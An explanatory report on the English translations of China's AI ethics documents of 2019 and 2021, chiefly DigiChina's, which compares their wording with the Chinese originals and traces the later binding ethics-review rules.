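# DigiChina and the English translations of China's AI ethics documents, 2019 to 2021

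## Who issued the documents, and who translated them

The Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence are short Chinese texts on the ethics of AI. Both come from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee ("the committee"), which China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019. The committee issued the Governance Principles, eight paragraphs on "responsible AI", on 17 June 2019. The longer Ethical Norms followed on 25 September 2021, with 25 articles for the people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI.

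Most foreign readers know these texts through English translations, which are easy to misattribute. DigiChina, an American project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, translated the Governance Principles on the day they appeared. It does not seem to have translated the 2021 Ethical Norms, since several searches in December 2026 found no DigiChina version. The full English versions they found came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and from a Beijing research centre with ties to Zeng Yi, a member of the committee. Anyone who cites "the DigiChina translation" of the Ethical Norms is probably quoting one of those two.

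### The committee

The Chinese original of the Governance Principles ends with a date and the signature 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019). The last five characters mean roughly "specialised committee", but translators have not settled on an English equivalent, so a search under one name will miss much of the material. DigiChina uses "Expert Committee" and CSET "Specialist Committee", while Chinese outlets tend to write "National Governance Committee". China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021) calls the same body a "National Special Committee" and the Ethical Norms a "Code of Ethics".

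Some writers credit the ministry with issuing the Governance Principles. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, does so in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021) and credits the experts only with drafting them. The committee signed the principles, though it is closely tied to the ministry. MERICS judged them the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time.

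Sources also differ on when the committee began. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019. DigiChina, citing the committee's chair, Xue Lan, gives March in the introduction to its translation, which the Washington think tank New America (2019) published as *Translation: Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*. There may have been a decision in February before the committee took shape in March, but this is a guess.

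DigiChina listed seven members:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chair)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an online retailer
- Yin Qi, Megvii, a company best known for facial recognition

Two of the seven worked for companies whose products the principles cover. No serving official is on the list, but Xue is close to government. Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, where Xue is dean, also lists Xue as a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Lecture slides at TU Wien show two more names near Zhou's: the investor Kai-Fu Lee and, under "Government", Li Meng of the ministry. DigiChina treated Lee as an outsider who reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting, so the slides may mix members with other participants.

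According to Xue, the ministry wanted the committee to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation. By May 2019 the minister, Wang Zhigang, was saying publicly that the committee was drafting principles. Less is known about the drafting of the Ethical Norms. The release notice that opens CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) mentions investigation, drafting and "solicitation of opinions", but does not name the drafters. Zeng dates their own membership from 2019 onwards on BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* page, but this does not establish that the same seven people from 2019 wrote the 2021 text.

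### The 2017 plan

The committee's work is part of a larger programme, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. The plan's goal is to bring Chinese AI to what DigiChina translates as a "world-leading level" by 2030, and it also has passages on policy and ethics. The Ministry of Science and Technology led its implementation, and at a meeting on 15 November 2017 the ministry launched two bodies for this purpose: a Promotion Office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and a Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 people, most of them academics.

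That advisory committee is separate from the governance committee that wrote the ethics texts, though their English names are easy to confuse and Xue Lan belonged to both. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* covers the advisory committee, the older of the two, whose job was to advise on major AI projects and the development of the industry. Its members attended a work conference of the Promotion Office on 15 February 2019, which may be related to CGTN's February date for the governance committee.

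In an October 2019 speech that appears in Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019), Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, listed the steps the ministry had taken to carry out the 2017 plan. They included the founding of the committee and the release of the Governance Principles, alongside a major research programme, 15 "open innovation platforms" built around leading companies, and six pilot zones in cities. In the preamble to the Ethical Norms, the committee cites the plan first and its own Governance Principles second. Readers who find either text alone in a collection of AI ethics codes can easily miss that it is also part of an industrial strategy.

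### The other statements of May and June 2019

The Governance Principles were the third Chinese statement on AI ethics in just over three weeks, and the three are easy to mix up.

The Beijing AI Principles came first. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released them on May 25 according to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, and on May 28 according to DigiChina. The fifteen principles fall under the headings of research and development, use, and governance. Zeng Yi, who by then was also on the ministry's committee, led the drafting. Tsinghua University, Peking University and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the principles. The academy published an official English version with the Chinese text, so foreign readers did not need DigiChina for this document.

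On 31 May the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published an 18-article draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline and invited comments until 30 June. DigiChina translated this draft, and its introduction (*Translation: Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'*, New America, 2019) called the alliance "pseudo-official" because a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had led the institutions that founded it in 2017. The alliance had more than 250 regular members, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. DigiChina could not tell whether all the members would sign a final version.

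The Joint Pledge was therefore linked to a different ministry, and it is also written from a different point of view. In it, companies and universities make commitments as "we", whereas the committee addresses everyone involved in AI from outside. The publication date misleads people, because DigiChina's translations of the pledge and the Governance Principles are both dated 17 June 2019, and both titles begin "Translation: Chinese". Three days later, Tai and Webster (2019) presented the two together in *DigiChina Digest* and pointed readers to the Beijing AI Principles as a third document of the same kind.

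Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found considerable similarity between the Governance Principles and the two earlier texts. The similarity is not surprising, since Zeng was involved in two of the three, and it is a reason not to count them as independent evidence of what Chinese institutions think.

### DigiChina

DigiChina began informally, its editor in chief recalls in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster*. People at think tanks, consultancies and universities wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to those who could not read them. After working together for a while, they approached New America, which agreed to host the project. Webster, then at Yale Law School's China Center, became its coordinator. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University was another founder.

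DigiChina published its first work in July 2017 and, in the same year, the first complete English translation of the national AI plan. That translation helped it attract a $250,000 grant in 2018 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint fund of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. By then DigiChina, which relied on volunteer translators, had published work by 12 scholars from 10 organisations. Hwang, the fund's director, justified the grant in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* by saying that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often went on "in a vacuum", without access to what the Chinese government had published. The grant was to pay for a larger archive of documents that would be free to use. The Ford Foundation later became the main funder.

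DigiChina says its purpose is to understand Chinese technology policy through primary sources, and it publishes analysis and expert opinion as well as translations. Webster hoped people could use the work "regardless of their approaches or ideologies". Outsiders run the project, with American funders and a Dutch academic partner, and there is no sign that the committee reviewed the English translations.

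DigiChina has moved from New America to Stanford University, which affects how its work is cited. On 6 June 2019, eleven days before the Governance Principles came out, New America (2019) announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford's new Cyber Policy Center. From March 2021 all new work appeared at Stanford, and in October 2021 the project republished its older work there. The Governance Principles date from the joint period and have a page at each institution. The Ethical Norms came out six months after the move, so a DigiChina translation of them, if one existed, would be at Stanford. DigiChina was still publishing new analysis in its newsletter in 2025.

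### Telling the English versions apart

The two DigiChina pages for the Governance Principles have the same English text, but only the New America page has an introduction, which lists the members, describes the drafting and compares the principles with the other statements of those weeks. The Stanford copy, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), has a link to the Chinese original followed by the translation. The Stanford copy of the Joint Pledge has also lost its introduction. However, any revisions would appear only on the Stanford site, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). It is sensible to quote the wording from Stanford and use the New America page for background.

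On the same date, 17 June, China Daily published another English text, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), under the committee's name. Four days later the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) reposted it on the site of the institute where Zeng works. This text is better evidence than DigiChina's of how the committee wanted to sound in English, but a byline in a state newspaper does not prove that the committee wrote or checked the translation.

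The Beijing centre published an English version of the Ethical Norms before CSET did. Its translation, *The Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, China*, is on the site of the AI Ethics and Governance Institute and dates from 27 September 2021, two days after the Chinese release. CSET's page has a note giving the exchange rate for 12 October. That page includes only the first four articles, and the other 21 are in a PDF, so anyone quoting a later article needs the PDF.

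| Text | English version | Date | Marks to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles | DigiChina | 17 June 2019 | Roman numerals; "safe/secure" with a slash; "Expert Committee" |
| Governance Principles | China Daily | 17 June 2019 | Arabic numerals; "Harmony and Human-friendly"; "National Governance Committee" |
| Ethical Norms | AI Ethics and Governance Institute (Beijing centre) | 27 September 2021 | "Chapter 1"; "people-oriented vision"; "National Governance Committee" |
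| Ethical Norms | CSET | 2021, not before 12 October | "Section I"; some Chinese terms in brackets; "Specialist Committee" |

Later users have mostly followed this division of labour. The CSET translator's notes refer readers to DigiChina for the 2017 plan and the Governance Principles, using the old New America addresses. For the Ethical Norms, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reused CSET's translation with acknowledgement, and the OECD policy database's entry *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* repeats CSET's description almost word for word. The slides at TU Wien cite China Daily for 2019 and CSET for 2021. None of these users cites a DigiChina version of the Ethical Norms, which is consistent with the search results.

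In August 2021 DigiChina translated draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which its *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) discusses, and in October it published a translation of a nine-agency document on governing algorithms. Webster has said that the project coordinates with other groups on translations. DigiChina may have left the Ethical Norms to CSET for that reason, though no one involved seems to have confirmed it.

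A careful reader is most likely to go wrong with AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, because its entries for the 2019 and 2021 texts use different translators. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) matches DigiChina's wording exactly, down to a missing space after the word "trustworthiness" in the fifth principle, but doesn't name a translator. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses the Beijing centre version and links to its source. In the 2019 entry, the committee wants to build "a community of common destiny for humanity", and in the 2021 entry, "a human community with a shared future". Both translate the same Chinese phrase, 人类命运共同体, so the difference is not a change in policy language.

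## Checking the 2019 Governance Principles against the Chinese

The Governance Principles consist of a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs, each with a short heading. The headings below are from DigiChina's translation, which New America first published, and each is accompanied by a summary of its paragraph.

- I. Harmony and friendliness. AI development should aim at "the common well-being of humanity" and conform to human values and ethics. Its premise should be "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights".
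- II. Fairness and justice. AI development should protect the rights and interests of stakeholders, promote equal opportunity, and "eliminate bias and discrimination" from data collection through to the finished application.
- III. Inclusivity and sharing. AI should serve green development, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups adapt. It should also avoid monopolies over data and platforms.
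- IV. Respect privacy. Individuals have a right to know and a right to choose. The handling of personal information needs limits and standards at every stage, including a way to revoke authorisation.
- V. Secure/safe and controllable. AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. Auditability and traceability are to follow gradually.
- VI. Shared responsibility. Developers and users should obey the law and ethical norms, and an accountability mechanism should make clear who answers for what.
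- VII. Open collaboration. Disciplines, regions and countries should work together towards an international governance framework, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices".
- VIII. Agile governance. Those who govern AI should keep improving their methods, apply the principles over a product's whole life cycle, and study the risks of more advanced AI.

Either English version is good enough for a summary like this one. A claim that depends on a single English word needs to be checked against the Chinese text, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), by the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Sun Yat-sen University hosts a copy that includes the committee's release note.

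Someone who reads no Chinese can still do most of the checking. The eight paragraphs and nearly all the sentences come in the same order in all three texts, so a reader can use the position of an English word to find the Chinese phrase, then get a first idea of its meaning from a dictionary. The reader can then compare the same passage in the version that China Daily published under the committee's name. If the two English versions differ, at least one has probably departed from the Chinese. Both may have departed from it even where they agree, so it also helps to see how the translators handled the same Chinese word elsewhere in the document.

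### The phrases side by side

| Place | Chinese | Literal sense | DigiChina | China Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 安全可靠可控 | anquan, reliable, controllable | "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" | "safety, reliability and controllability" |
| Preamble | 经济、社会及生态可持续发展 | sustainable development of economy, society and ecology | "economically, socially, and ecologically sustainable development" | "pillars of the UN sustainable development goals" |
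| I | 社会安全 | anquan of society | "societal security" | "social security" |
| I | 尊重人类权益 | respect the rights and interests of humankind | "respecting human rights" | "respecting human rights" |
| II | 消除偏见和歧视 | eliminate bias and discrimination | "eliminate" | "eliminated as much as possible" |
| III | 开放有序竞争 | open and orderly competition | "open and orderly" | "open and fair" |
| IV | 反对 | oppose (theft of personal data, etc.) | "combat" | "strictly prohibited" |
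| V | 抗干扰性 | resistance to interference | "tamper-resistance" | "anti-interference performance" |
| V | 人工智能安全评估 | AI anquan assessment | "AI security assessment" | "AI safety assessment" |
| VI | 人类知情权 | people's right to know | "human right to know" | "should be informed" |
| VIII | 有序发展 | orderly development | "orderly" | "healthy" |
| VIII | (nothing) | | (nothing) | "adaptive and inclusive" |
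| VIII | 未来更高级人工智能 | more advanced AI of the future | "increasingly advanced AI" | "higher level of AI in the future" |
| VIII | 有利于人类 | beneficial to humanity | "beneficial to society" | "beneficial for human society" |

DigiChina's translation is usually closer to the Chinese than China Daily's. Its translators work clause by clause, even where this makes the English stiff. The China Daily version reads more as if someone had rewritten the text for foreign readers.

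### What China Daily added and changed

The clearest case is in the preamble. The Chinese mentions sustainable development in general terms and never refers to the United Nations, but China Daily's version supports the UN's sustainable development goals. In principle VIII, China Daily adds that governance "should be adaptive and inclusive" and, later in the same sentence, adds engagement with many stakeholders. "Adaptive" is a fair gloss on "agile", but nothing in the Chinese of principle VIII corresponds to "inclusive". A writer who says the committee endorsed the UN goals or promised inclusive governance is relying on words that appear only in this English version.

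A less obvious change is that China Daily never uses the word "orderly". The committee uses the Chinese word, 有序, once for competition and once for the development of AI, where China Daily has "fair" competition and "healthy" development. Fair competition is a familiar idea in Western competition law, while orderly competition suggests an authority that keeps the market within bounds, so the two words would support quite different accounts of what the committee wanted.

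China Daily's translation adds "as much as possible" to the sentence on bias in principle II, a qualifier that is not in the Chinese. A developer could use this wording to excuse bias that the Chinese does not excuse. In principle III, the committee did qualify the same verb, 消除, writing that AI should *strive* to eliminate the digital divide (努力消除). China Daily's qualifier still has some basis, since the sentence on bias begins with "continuously raising the level of technology", which implies gradual work, and nobody knows how to remove all bias from an AI system.

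China Daily also strengthens the text in places. On the theft and leaking of personal information, the committee uses 反对, "oppose", which China Daily translates as "strictly prohibited". DigiChina's "combat" is also too strong, though less so. China Daily uses "strictly prohibited" again in principle VI, where the Chinese calls for guarding against illegal uses of AI. Under principle I, AI development should avoid misuse and prohibit abuse or malicious use. DigiChina keeps that distinction, while China Daily's version calls for preventing all of them "by all means".

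Nobody involved seems to have explained these changes. Liu lists the eight headings in nearly the same English, including the ungrammatical "Harmony and human-friendly", so some English text probably circulated at the launch. Committee members also talked to reporters. In China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019), Xue Lan spoke about deepfakes and data privacy, and Li Renhan said that regulation should "leave room for exploration and growth". Zeng Yi told Liu that many companies took a "human-centric" approach, whereas China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology. Zeng's comment helps somewhat with the first principle, but none of the three discussed the disputed phrases.

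The release note mentions an online call for suggestions, repeated discussion among experts and consultation with various parties, but quotes none of the comments. The comparison can therefore show where an English version differs from the Chinese, but not why, or what the drafters intended.

### Where DigiChina drifts

DigiChina also makes mistakes, and they are easy to trust because its translations are so literal. Its translation ends by saying that AI should always move in a direction "beneficial to society", but the Chinese is 有利于人类, "beneficial to humanity". A reader could take "society" to mean Chinese society or social order, and the Chinese phrase mentions neither. China Daily's "human society" is closer, though still not exact.

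In principle V, 抗干扰性 means resistance to interference, which can be accidental, like noise in a signal. DigiChina translates it as "tamper-resistance", which narrows the requirement to attacks, because tampering requires a person. The translation also wrongly suggests a link with principle IV, where DigiChina correctly uses "tampering" for a different Chinese word, 篡改, in the passage on personal information.

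"The human right to know" in principle VI is ambiguous. It can sound as if the committee had declared access to information a human right, but the Chinese refers only to people's right to know, and principle IV uses the same term, 知情权, for individuals. China Daily drops the right altogether, saying only that users and other stakeholders "should be informed".

DigiChina's translation also has smaller errors. It has "swarm integrated intelligence" in the preamble where the Chinese has "open", and in principle VIII it omits the word for "promptly" (及时) from the clause on finding and resolving risks. China Daily translates both correctly. DigiChina also refers to the "natural laws" of AI development, although 规律 means regularities or laws of any kind. Neither copy of DigiChina's translation has notes on these choices.

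DigiChina's imperatives ("Improve", "Prevent", "Encourage") can also sound misleadingly like commands. Chinese sentences often have no subject, and these continue from the preamble, where the committee writes that the parties *should* (应) follow the principles. China Daily repeats "should" nearly everywhere, which is less literal but conveys the tone better.

### Safety or security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and it occurs five times in the Governance Principles. DigiChina uses a slash for three of these: "safe/secure" in the preamble, "Secure/safe" in the heading of principle V, and "safety/security" in the paragraph below it. It uses only "security" for the other two, in "societal security" in principle I and "AI security assessment" at the end of principle V. China Daily uses "safety" everywhere except principle I, where it has "social security", a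 term many English readers associate with pensions.

To choose between "safety" and "security", a translator has to decide what kind of danger the author means. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of a Chinese standard for generative AI, explains in a note that CSET uses "safety" for accidents and unforeseen problems and "security" for deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET chose "safety" in most places because it judged that the standard was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, although the Chinese authors' own English title uses "security".

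By CSET's test, China Daily's choice of "safety" is reasonable for principle V, because most of the paragraph is about transparency, reliability and control, which concern how well a system works. English-speaking specialists would also look for the phrase "AI safety". Someone who searches DigiChina's text for an early Chinese call for AI safety assessments will not find that phrase, because DigiChina uses "AI security assessment".

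The argument for writing "safety/security" is that the committee did not choose between the two meanings. Robustness and resistance to interference protect against both attackers and accidents. The English version of the Beijing AI Principles, as recorded by the AI Ethics and Governance Institute, calls for "the safety and security for the AI system itself". Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) also uses "AI safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous. Concordia counts misuse of AI under safety, while CSET counts deliberate abuse under security, so the boundary between the English words is not settled either.

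*Anquan* also has a political sense that the translation "safety" tends to obscure. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that China's internet regulator released in 2025 in the name of AI *anquan*. Developers must guard against 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update every month. China Media Project concludes that political security has priority under this heading, a very different emphasis from CSET's note on a standard from the same family. The standards came six years after the Governance Principles and from another agency, so they show how broadly the word can be used but not what the committee meant by it in 2019.

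"Safety/security" is the safer choice for a quotation, though DigiChina does not use it consistently and it was not an established house style. In 2018 New America published a DigiChina translation, by Jeffrey Ding, of excerpts from a white paper on AI standards, and that translation mostly uses "safety" and occasionally "security". The switch from "safety/security" to "security" within principle V can't support an argument about the text's meaning, because the Chinese word is the same.

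### The clause on more advanced AI

The last sentence of principle VIII calls for continuous research into, and anticipation of, the potential risks of 未来更高级人工智能, "more advanced AI of the future", to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. DigiChina applies "future" to the risks instead of the AI and translates 更高级 as "increasingly advanced", which suggests gradual progress from present systems. China Daily's "higher level of AI in the future" is awkward but keeps the structure of the Chinese.

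The committee does not use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The term does appear in the Beijing AI Principles, in a clause called "Long-term Planning", which encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence and ends with the hope that AI "will always be beneficial to society and nature". The committee's sentence has the same structure, and Zeng was involved in both documents, so it may well be a more cautious version of the same idea.

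Even on that reading, the clause provides only for study and foresight. It does not define "more advanced", assign the research to anyone, or provide for stopping if the results are bad. It is fair evidence that a committee under a Chinese ministry was considering the risks of future AI in 2019, but not that the committee had a policy on them.

### "Human rights" and the 2023 Initiative

The phrase that matters most for comparisons with the West is in principle I, where both English versions have "respecting human rights". The Chinese is 尊重人类权益, respect for the quanyi (权益) of humankind (人类). Quanyi means "rights and interests", a broader and less specific term than renquan (人权), the usual word for human rights. Renquan does not occur anywhere in the Governance Principles. Its absence is easy to miss because 人类权益 contains both characters of 人权 with another one in between.

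The translators knew the usual rendering of quanyi, since both versions have "rights and interests" in principle II, which refers to the quanyi of stakeholders. Their different choice in principle I is defensible, because the quanyi there belongs to all of humankind and "the rights and interests of humankind" is clumsy English. The committee's byline on the China Daily version also slightly supports "human rights". But the committee used renquan in the Ethical Norms two years later, so it was free to use the word, at least by then.

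The Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals China made to other governments in October 2023, offers a useful later check. In the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the first proposal repeats two phrases from principle I almost word for word. One makes the common well-being of humanity the goal, and the other makes social anquan and respect for 人类权益 the premise. Elsewhere the Initiative lists the four qualities in principle V in the same order (可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖) and repeats much of the 2019 wording on stolen and leaked personal information. The Initiative probably draws on the Governance Principles or on a text based on them.

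The English version, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has "respecting the rights and interests of humanity". The ministry thus gave foreign governments the literal rendering, which neither 2019 translation had used. The *Initiative* also has "oppose" for 反对, where DigiChina has "combat" and China Daily has a strict prohibition. However, it uses "social security", as China Daily does, so it is not always the better guide.

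The rendering is still in use. China (2025) sent the Initiative to a United Nations commission on science and technology in both languages, with the Chinese phrase and its English translation unchanged. The submission also includes the Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025, which do not repeat the phrase. Official translations of quanyi vary, though. In the same submission, the digital quanyi of women and children are "rights" in a plan from 2024 and "rights and interests" in the one from 2025. "Rights" alone is therefore an acceptable translation. "Human rights" goes further, because in English it suggests a particular body of treaties and law.

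The foreign ministry's wording is good evidence of how the Chinese state now translates the phrase into English. But it came four years later and from a different institution, so it cannot show that the committee meant something narrower than human rights in 2019. Analysts have still drawn conclusions from the English words. The phrase is best quoted as "respecting the rights and interests of humanity (尊重人类权益)", with a note that both 2019 translations have "human rights".

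## Reading the 2021 Ethical Norms and judging what they bind

In the Governance Principles, the committee mostly addressed everyone involved in AI at once. In the Ethical Norms it divided the duties among those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. The committee's Chinese text has six chapters. Article 3, in the opening chapter, sets six basic requirements for everyone: advance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and *anquan*, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve ethical literacy. The next four chapters contain 18 specific requirements, one to an article:

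- Management (Articles 5 to 9): agile governance, setting an example, the correct use of power, risk prevention, and inclusive openness.
- Research and development (Articles 10 to 13): self-discipline, data quality, *anquan* and transparency, and the avoidance of bias.
- Supply (Articles 14 to 17): market rules, quality control, users' rights, and emergency plans.
- Use (Articles 18 to 22): well-intentioned use, the avoidance of misuse, a ban on malicious use, feedback about problems, and the skills to use AI well.

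The last three articles deal with implementation.

Article 2 defines these activities broadly. "Management" includes making policy, laws and technical standards, allocating resources and supervising others, which is mostly the work of officials. "Use" includes buying and consuming AI products, so ordinary customers have duties too. Under Article 21, users who notice security flaws, gaps in the law or outdated regulation should report these problems and help solve them.

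### What the committee added after 2019

The largest addition concerns human control. In 2019 the committee wanted AI systems to be "controllable" but did not say who should control them. Under Article 3(4) of the Ethical Norms, humans should have full power to make their own decisions, including the right to choose whether to accept an AI service and the right to withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system at any time. The article also requires that AI always remain under human control.

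These rights belong to 人类, humans in general, so it is unclear whether a single customer could demand that a company stop its system. Article 16 is more practical. Suppliers should tell users when a product uses AI, state what it can and cannot do, and give them a simple way to choose or leave the AI mode. Under Article 19, users should also respect others' right not to use AI.

Article 3(5) makes humans ultimately responsible for AI, which rules out treating an AI system as responsible for its own actions. The 2019 principle of shared responsibility covered developers and users but did not rule this out. Article 3(5) does not specify which human is responsible, and the committee only asks for the responsibilities of those involved to be made clear. Under Article 17, suppliers should also prepare plans to compensate for losses.

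Article 7 limits the power of those who manage AI. They should define the boundaries of their authority, set conditions and procedures for using it, and protect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and *anquan*. The committee prohibits improper uses of power that harm the lawful rights and interests of individuals or organisations. Such a clause is unusual in a code that many readers take to be about companies. But Article 7 includes no complaints procedure for someone whose rights an official has violated.

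The committee also names human rights directly in Article 3(1), using *renquan* (人权), the term missing from the 2019 text. The same paragraph includes instructions to follow "national or regional" ethics and put the public interest first, but doesn't explain what should happen when these conflict with human rights. It refers to no treaty or list of rights.

The Ethical Norms have no counterpart to the 2019 clause on the risks of more advanced AI. Their Article 8 covers the potential risks of AI development in general.

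### Where the English versions differ

The two full English versions, CSET's and the Beijing centre's, each give a fair idea of the text. These phrases from the preamble and first chapter show where the two differ from each other or from the Chinese. The Beijing wording comes from AGORA's copy.

| Place | Chinese | Literal sense | CSET | Beijing centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 发展规划 | development plan | "Development Action Plan" | "Development Plan" |
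| 1 | 安全 | anquan | "security" | "safety and security" |
| 3(1) | 人类根本利益诉求 | claims based on humanity's fundamental interests | "appeals to fundamental human interests" | "the fundamental interests of humankind" |
| 3(2) | 特殊群体 | special groups | "special groups" | "underrepresented groups" |
| 3(4) | 充分自主决策权 | full power to decide for oneself | "fully autonomous decision-making rights" | "the full power for decision-making" |
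| 3(4) | 中止 | suspend | "terminate" | "suspend" |
| 3(4) | 人类控制 | human control | "human control" | "meaningful human control" |
| 3(5) | 最终责任主体 | party ultimately responsible | "ultimately responsible entities" | "ultimate liable subjects" |

The most important addition is the Beijing centre's "meaningful". "Meaningful human control" is a stock phrase in international debates about autonomous weapons, where it usually implies that a person who merely presses a button is not in control. The Chinese has only "human control", so the Beijing version is not evidence that the committee adopted the stricter standard. Some members may still have understood the clause this way, since Zeng Yi has links to both the centre and the committee.

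CSET makes its own mistake in the same paragraph, translating humans' right to 中止 an AI system as a right to "terminate" it. 中止 means to suspend or break off, and a suspended system can start again, so the Beijing centre's "suspend" is right. The Chinese for "terminate" is 终止, which has the same pronunciation (*zhongzhi*) and differs only in the first character.

In Article 10, the committee asks developers to carry out 自我审查, which the Beijing centre translates as "self-censorship". Here the term means that developers check their own work against ethical standards, so "self-review" would be better, though the Chinese can mean "self-censorship" elsewhere. The centre translates 审查 as "review" in Article 13, where the committee asks for stronger ethics review to avoid bias. A reader who found Article 10 in AGORA could easily conclude that China was telling AI researchers to censor themselves.

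"Liable" in Article 3(5) is also risky, because it suggests liability in court. The Chinese word, 责任, covers moral and practical responsibility as well.

### Whether anyone has to comply

Parts of the Ethical Norms look like a law. The articles are numbered, some prohibit things outright, and Article 25 puts the norms into effect on the day of publication. Both English versions use "shall" in Article 3 and "should" in Article 4, but the Chinese word is 应 in both articles, so the change has no significance. Chinese ministries also use 应 in binding rules, so the word doesn't show whether the norms are binding.

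The rest of the text is better evidence of what the norms bind. An expert committee signed it. The Ministry of Science and Technology published it, but the release notice describes its purpose as "ethical guidance" (伦理指引). Article 23 makes the committee responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their implementation, but gives it no power to investigate or punish anyone. Under Article 24, government departments, companies, universities and other bodies *may* (可) draw up more specific rules. CSET's introduction notes that the document neither specifies how to enforce the norms nor mentions punishments.

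The Ethical Norms are therefore guidance with official backing, and ignoring them is not in itself illegal. The same is true of the Governance Principles, which, unlike the Ethical Norms, have no chapter on implementation. The law separately requires some of the conduct in the Ethical Norms. Article 11, for example, tells developers to obey data laws, and a company that breaks those laws faces their penalties regardless of the Norms.

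AGORA gets the status wrong in a different way. Its entry labels the Ethical Norms as "proposed" by the central government but "not yet enacted", with a warning that the text is not final. Article 25 in AGORA's own copy shows that they were final on 25 September 2021. The entry also describes the document as applying primarily to the private sector, which is doubtful because five of the 18 specific requirements are for management. AGORA notes that a second editor has not yet checked its summary.

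Guidance can still change what companies do, but the evidence for this is thin. The main claim about the 2019 Governance Principles comes from Xue Lan, the committee's chair, who said a year after their release that more AI companies had issued internal management policies based on them (Dou, 2020, *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*). Dou names no companies and gives no number, and Xue had an interest in the principles' success. In the same interview, Xue said companies still needed to reduce their access to user data and protect it better.

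### The rules that came later

Binding rules on AI ethics came through a separate policy, which covered ethics across all of science. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it in March 2022, and it is available in English as CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The policy named AI as a key field alongside life science and medicine, and called for turning important ethics norms into laws and regulations.

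Ten bodies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology later issued review rules, which took effect on 1 December 2023. Article 4 of CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) requires organisations working in fields such as AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Authorities can penalise anyone who carries out a project without the required approval.

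In 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued a version for AI, the *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), which sets out trial measures for ethics review and is dated 20 March. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the announcement on 3 April. The industry ministry now leads on AI ethics, while the science ministry, to which the committee belongs, oversees science ethics as a whole.

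The 2026 measures apply to AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The person in charge of such a project must apply to their organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if there is no suitable committee. The application includes the algorithms and data sources, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend a normal review meeting, and the decision is generally due within 30 days.

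Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. Under controllability, they ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in the system's basic operation. This is the closest the measures come to the Ethical Norms' clause on human control, and it is part of a review that projects must pass. Reviewers normally follow up at least once a year and can suspend or terminate a project.

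Three kinds of project need a further review by outside experts, which the authorities organise. They are listed in the annex to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an unofficial English translation:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
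- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

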